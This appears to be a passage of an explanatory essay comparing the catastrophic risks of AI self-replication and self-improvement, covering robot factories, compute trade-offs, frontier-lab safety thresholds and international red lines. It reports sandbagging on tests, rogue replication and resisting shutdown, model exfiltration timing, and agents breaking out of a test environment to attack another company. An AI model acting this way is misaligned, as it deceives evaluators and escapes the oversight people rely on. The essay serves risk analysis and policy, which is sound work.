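| A builds two Bs | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A converts one B into a C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C converts the other B into an A | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first copy takes four actions, two to build and two to convert. The next takes only two because the C is still there. An A builds another B, and the C converts it. Copying requires both steps, because A can only build Bs that do nothing until they are converted, and there would never be more than one robot without building.

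The Cs also limit how fast the As can multiply. If a conversion takes a day and there is only one C, the number of As rises by at most one a day, however many of them are building Bs. The number of As can grow exponentially only if they keep turning some of the Bs into Cs. Cs can also reduce the number of As by converting them back into Bs.

Each of these robots modifies another robot rather than itself, and only the group as a whole changes its own members. Whether A has replicated also depends on the tolerance for differences between the original and the copy. If any robot counts as a copy, A replicates as soon as it builds its first B. *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* accordingly treats perfect replication as the limiting case of reproduction as variation decreases.

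### Changed successors and additional workers

Copying can also spread improvements without random mutation. Von Neumann's constructor, A, builds whatever the tape describes, so a machine can make an offspring unlike itself and give it the instructions for building more of the new kind. If the offspring is A + B + C + D′, it can copy itself, and its descendants will all have D′. Freitas and Merkle note that these descendants may not resemble their "grandparent" at all.

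Someone or something has to write the description of D′ and judge whether D′ is better than D. An engineer can do this, or the parent can, as the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine do when they add features to copies of their code. The parent stays the same, but if each successor takes over its parent's job and designs the next one, the series changes much as a single self-modifying machine would. According to Hickinbotham and Stepney, organisms avoid the endless series of monitors in a similar way, because change occurs from one generation to the next and each organism can function without a complete record of its ancestors.

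Copies can also search for improvements. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* mentions loops that Chou and Reggia designed to solve logic puzzles, in which a set of yes-or-no answers must satisfy a list of conditions. Each new loop receives a partial solution, changes it during copying and passes it on. The method is inefficient because the number of possible combinations of answers doubles with each additional question, from more than a million for 20 questions to more than a trillion for 40.

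Testing a robot's design is a better use for identical copies. The robot testing whether slower fingers drop fewer parts needed 19 hours to try both routines often enough. A hundred identical robots could do it in about 11 minutes, and the factory could then send the better routine to all of them. Exact copying helps because a result from one robot holds for the others. If their grippers differed, the factory would need more tests to separate the effect of the routine from the differences between the robots.

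Identical copies are less useful for judging an idea by discussion. If one AI model overlooks a flaw in a design, a hundred copies with the same weights and information may well overlook it too, so their agreement adds little evidence that the design is sound.

Copies of an AI model also need chips, which researchers could otherwise use for experiments. Cotra's formula makes the pace of discovery proportional to the square root of labour times computing power for experiments. Suppose that AI copies do all the research, that a laboratory has K chips, and that it uses a fraction x of them to run the copies and the rest for experiments. Then

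pace ∝ √(xK × (1 − x)K) = K√(x(1 − x)).

If the laboratory raises x from 10% to 50%, it has five times as many AI researchers, but discovery is only 1.7 times as fast. If it raises x to 90%, the pace falls back to where it was at 10%, because only 10% of the chips are left to test ideas. Copies speed up discovery more when they come with their own chips. With twice as many chips and the same x, the pace doubles.

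## Which capacity carries the catastrophic risk

A laboratory that fills new chips with copies of an AI researcher uses replication and self-improvement together. Comparing their risks means separating them again, and deciding how much harm counts as catastrophic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, counts harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A robot that orders an unauthorised copy of itself does nothing on that scale, and neither does a robot that improves its own grip. Either process would have to go much further, and they grow in different ways:

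| | Robots that build robots | AI models that copy themselves | AI that improves AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What grows | Number of robots and factories | Number of running copies | Ability |
| How fast | Doubles in about a year at best | Could double in days, by Zhou and Freeman's forecast | Progress about twice as fast as before at Anthropic, by METR's estimate |
| What limits it | Factories, electricity, scarce parts | Access to computers and money for rent | Chips, and tests that tell better from worse |
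| How people notice | Building sites, orders, power use | Bills, network traffic, slow devices | Test results |
| Where to stop it | Any essential supplier | A shared server if there is one, otherwise every computer | A few companies' data centres |

Robot factories are the easiest of these to detect because the power stations they need are hard to hide. An improved AI model may run on the same servers as the old one and use no more electricity. People measure its ability by testing it, but a model may do worse in a test than in real use, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging". Under OpenAI's framework, testers should find a way to overcome this or assume a cautious upper bound for the model's true ability.

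It is easier to stop AI improvement than to notice it, at least while it depends on scarce chips in a few places. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication.

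An unusual bill may reveal a copy of a model running on someone else's computer, but removing that copy leaves the others running. The moment when a model leaves its developer's data centre is therefore especially important. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

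Uploading a one-terabyte model takes just over two hours at one gigabit a second, so a developer who responds within an hour can interrupt it. At ten gigabits a second, the upload takes only 13 minutes. A developer can therefore gain time by limiting how fast data can leave the building.

### The case against self-improvement

Copies of a weak system are still weak. Suppose that a safeguard holds against a certain AI agent 9,999 times out of 10,000. If 10,000 copies each try once, and chance alone decides each attempt, the probability that at least one gets through is

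1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

But identical copies tend to fail for the same reason. A thousand copies of a chess beginner, voting on every move, would still lose to a grandmaster. Similarly, if an agent fails because it cannot work out how the safeguard operates, its copies cannot either, and the probability that any of them succeeds stays close to zero.

A system that improves can also outgrow the safeguards designed for its earlier versions. OpenAI's framework gives the example of a new generation of models arriving after four weeks, at five times the 2024 pace, which implies that a generation used to take about 20 weeks. Suppose that testing a new generation and adapting the safeguards to it takes 16 weeks. At the 2024 pace, people would finish this work four weeks before the next generation arrived, but at five times that pace, four more generations would arrive by the time they finished.

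AI could also speed up the work on safeguards. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the safeguard work also went five times as fast, it would take just over three weeks, and the safeguards would again be ready in time. But each generation's safety would then depend on the reliability of the models that designed its safeguards.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) distinguishes the danger of rapidly advancing AI abilities from the dangers of automating AI research. When AI agents can do a company's research, competition may push the company to delegate much of it to them. People who no longer do the work are less likely to notice a mistake or a deliberate flaw in it.

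Improving a model can also enable it to replicate, but making copies of itself does not make a model more capable. In Pan and colleagues' tests, larger models generally copied themselves more reliably than small ones.

This argument concerns general ability, which much self-modification does not improve. AlphaZero taught itself to play Go better than any human champion, but this was not dangerous because skill at Go does not help anyone get around a safeguard. A robot that edits its program at random will usually make itself worse. Even real improvement may level off, as it does in Good's argument if r stays below 1.

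A model can become dangerously capable without modifying itself, because engineers improving it by hand may arrive at the same model, only later. Self-improvement makes the danger worse by giving people less time to prepare and a smaller role in the model's development.

### The case against replication

A replicator can be weak and still do harm, as viruses and prions do. Copying also makes a system hard to remove. Suppose investigators have a 90% chance of finding any one copy of a rogue AI agent. If 50 copies are running in unconnected places, the chance of finding them all is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%, and any copy they miss can replicate again.

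This calculation also assumes that the copies are independent. If they all rely on one company's hosted model, the company can stop them all by cutting off access. A single countermeasure may also stop every copy that shares a software flaw. Copies spread over many owners and countries are harder to stop.

Copies also compete with people and with one another for computers, electricity and customers, even if none of them has a harmful aim. If the copies vary, selection favours those that spread best, whatever their makers wanted and even if no copy changes its own design.

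In rogue replication, which combines these worries, an AI agent escapes its developer's control, obtains computers, and copies itself onto them until nobody can find and stop all the copies. This does not require a drive to survive. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests a simpler explanation for such behaviour inside AI companies, that training encourages models to solve their tasks by any means available.

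OpenAI defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a model's ability to "survive, replicate, resist shutdown", obtain what it needs to keep running and expand, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. The definition applies whether the model acts on instructions or on its own initiative.

For ordinary crime to reach that level of harm, the population would have to be very large. If each copy stole $100 a day after paying for its computer, or $36,500 a year, about 5.5 million copies would have to work for a year to steal $200 billion. If each needed a machine that costs $2 an hour, the total rent would be $263 million a day, which would be hard to hide even behind thousands of false names.

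Victims may lose more than the copies gain. If they lose ten dollars for every dollar gained, 550,000 copies are enough. Fewer copies could do the same damage if they were more capable, and an agent able to design a biological weapon might cause severe harm without copying itself.

The need for such numbers may help explain why OpenAI gives replication a lower priority. The company tracks a capability closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 it judged that self-improvement posed a distinct risk of this kind, but that the threat models for replication (accounts of how it would lead to severe harm) were not yet mature enough. OpenAI made replication a "research category", which it studies further and may later promote. The difficulty of finding every copy is the strongest part of the case for promoting it, and severity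 looks like the weakest.

OpenAI's definition also makes replication look less dangerous than it may be. It excludes harm that depends on capabilities in the tracked categories, so an agent that spreads by breaking into computers is counted under cybersecurity instead. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it leaves mainly agents that rent their computers and commit ordinary crimes, and it would take a very large number of these to cause a catastrophe.

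The replication experiments of 2026 make the scenario more plausible but don't show how severe the harm would be. Kurtzer objects that Zhou and Freeman's target machines required no login, which is a reason to expect slower spread in the real world. The objection doesn't address what the copies could do once running, which depends on their ability.

General ability is the source of most of the catastrophic risk, and replication makes that risk harder to contain. Hosting companies and the police can, with some effort, gradually shut down a population of mediocre agents. If a very capable system runs in only one data centre, its owners can switch it off if they notice the danger in time. If it has copies in many places, people can't rely on outwitting it or on finding every copy. At that point, it makes little difference whether the system became so capable by modifying itself or through the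 work of its engineers.

### From a shared red line to separate thresholds

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts copying and improvement under one red line, "Autonomous Replication or Improvement". It says that no AI system may be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers exact copies as well as "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". An AI agent that trains a better successor would therefore cross the line even if it never changed itself.

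*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically. But the proposal's wording is hard to apply. It forbids the ability as well as the act, so some of the systems that Pan and colleagues tested had arguably crossed the red line within a year. Those systems had approval, because the researchers had asked them to make copies, but they copied themselves without assistance.

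The statement still permits AI agents that help with a company's research, because people approve the work and take part in it. But it sets no minimum for approval or assistance. People could give a single approval for a whole series of training runs, supply the chips and electricity, and argue that they had assisted with every run.

The statement also calls for governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. A threshold for computing power would cover the large training runs that produce the most capable models. It would be much less useful against replication, because models small enough to run on cheap devices can already do many of the steps involved.

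Companies have since treated the two capacities separately in their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies. In April 2025, OpenAI split its single Model Autonomy category, making self-improvement a tracked category with two thresholds and moving replication to the research categories.

A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have helped in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. For OpenAI, the sign of this can be either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generation of improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months. OpenAI must have strong security controls for a model at the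 High threshold, and at the Critical threshold it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, is at the High level for self-improvement, while its companion GPT-6.2 Sol is below it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on both models, still assesses the three tracked categories of the 2025 framework: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. Replication has no threshold of its own.

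*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical threshold comes too late and that nobody can measure it. One sign of reaching the threshold is a rapid pace of generational improvement sustained for several months, but OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or say how many months "several" means. If it means six, and each generation takes four weeks, six generations will have passed before this sign is complete. The other sign, a superhuman research agent, should be recognisable sooner, but OpenAI would again be the judge. The critique adds that in the safety report on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that had no external evaluators.

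The critique instead proposes halting when a model can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person two months. An independent body would measure this. This threshold would be easier to check, but it tracks the length of tasks a model can handle rather than the speed of AI research, so it could require a halt too early or too late.

OpenAI's experience with cybersecurity suggests that a halt can delay a model without keeping it off the market. The 2025 framework prescribes the same halt for a Critical rating in that category. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached this level. It tightened security and kept many of the model's training and evaluation runs paused until they met the new standard. Fortune (2026) reports that the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model with a Critical cybersecurity rating, in early September.

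The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. That judgement would be hard to make in a race to automate research, where a few weeks could matter.

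Anthropic also replaced autonomous replication, one of its early thresholds, with AI research in a later version of its policy. *OpenAI’s red line* notes that Anthropic set its threshold at a doubling of the pace rather than a fivefold increase. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was close to a doubling, but its range was too wide to settle whether the company has reached such a threshold.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external reviews. These measures can give outsiders more information about a danger, but they do not require anyone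 to stop at a particular point.

The first framework from Google DeepMind (2024) had a domain called Autonomy and another for machine-learning research. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, has no domain called Autonomy. It combines machine-learning research with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, in a section that also includes a level for stealth and situational awareness. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment of the new version, calls it an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on the company's internal judgement.

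TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, has also written that AI shows "a self-accelerating trend" that includes recursive self-improvement, as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

Ranking self-improvement as a greater risk than replication is reasonable as long as the developer can halt the improvement. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* sets the goal of building an automated AI researcher while "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". But if a model can copy itself to computers outside the company, halting the company's own work may no longer stop the improvement.

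OpenAI's framework includes a version of this problem under cybersecurity. A model that can act independently for long periods and get past the company's restrictions and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to control every other risk. Fortune reports that a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Breaking out is not the same as replicating, but a model has to break out before it can copy itself elsewhere. Tests for replication therefore also test whether a developer could still halt a model.

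### A robot factory under human control

In a future version of the Liuzhou factory, humanoids could do all the assembly, completing a robot every ten minutes. People would still decide how many robots to make, buy the parts and approve software updates. Although the robots would be building other humanoids, the factory would not be dangerous as long as its managers could stop the line and had no harmful plans.

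Suppose a fault in the control software keeps the line running against the managers' wishes. With 30 days of parts in stock, it can make 4,320 robots before the parts run out. The managers can refuse further deliveries and cut off the electricity that powers the line and charges the robots. Thousands of unwanted humanoids would be a costly accident, but they would be far more dangerous if a capable program could direct them outside the factory and keep them charged.

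Replacing the software of existing robots is a faster route to the same danger. Suppose the manufacturer has sold 100,000 robots, built over ten years, and all of them receive updates from one server. A hostile control program could reach them all in a night. The number of robots would stay the same, and none would have rewritten its own program. In von Neumann's terms, the bodies are already part of the substrate, so only the description has to be copied.

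The factory would become a catastrophic threat only if the program controlling it pursued something people would want to stop, and was capable enough to pursue it in places it was not designed for. Self-improvement could provide that ability, as could an ordinary update from the manufacturer. People would also have to lose the means of stopping it. At present, hundreds of suppliers could withhold parts, the electricity company could cut the power, and engineers could switch off the server.

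Greater closure could remove many of these means. If robots also make the reducers and chips, run the power stations and drive the lorries, no human supplier is left to refuse an order. If different companies run these businesses with different software, a fault in one company's program still leaves the others able to cut off the factory, but if the same program runs all of them, they may all fail together.

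Human control does not make the factory safe for everyone either. A government or company that controlled a closed robot industry could use it against other people even if the software had no faults and the robots never modified themselves or went rogue. The robots would only have to obey orders that human workers or soldiers might refuse.

Forbidding robots to assemble robots would do little to reduce these risks. It would slow production, but the robots already in use would still take instructions from one server. The manufacturer could reduce that risk more cheaply by requiring several people to approve each update, sending it to a few robots before the rest, and fitting an emergency stop that software cannot disable. To guard against misuse by the manufacturer, some of the approvers would have to work for someone else.
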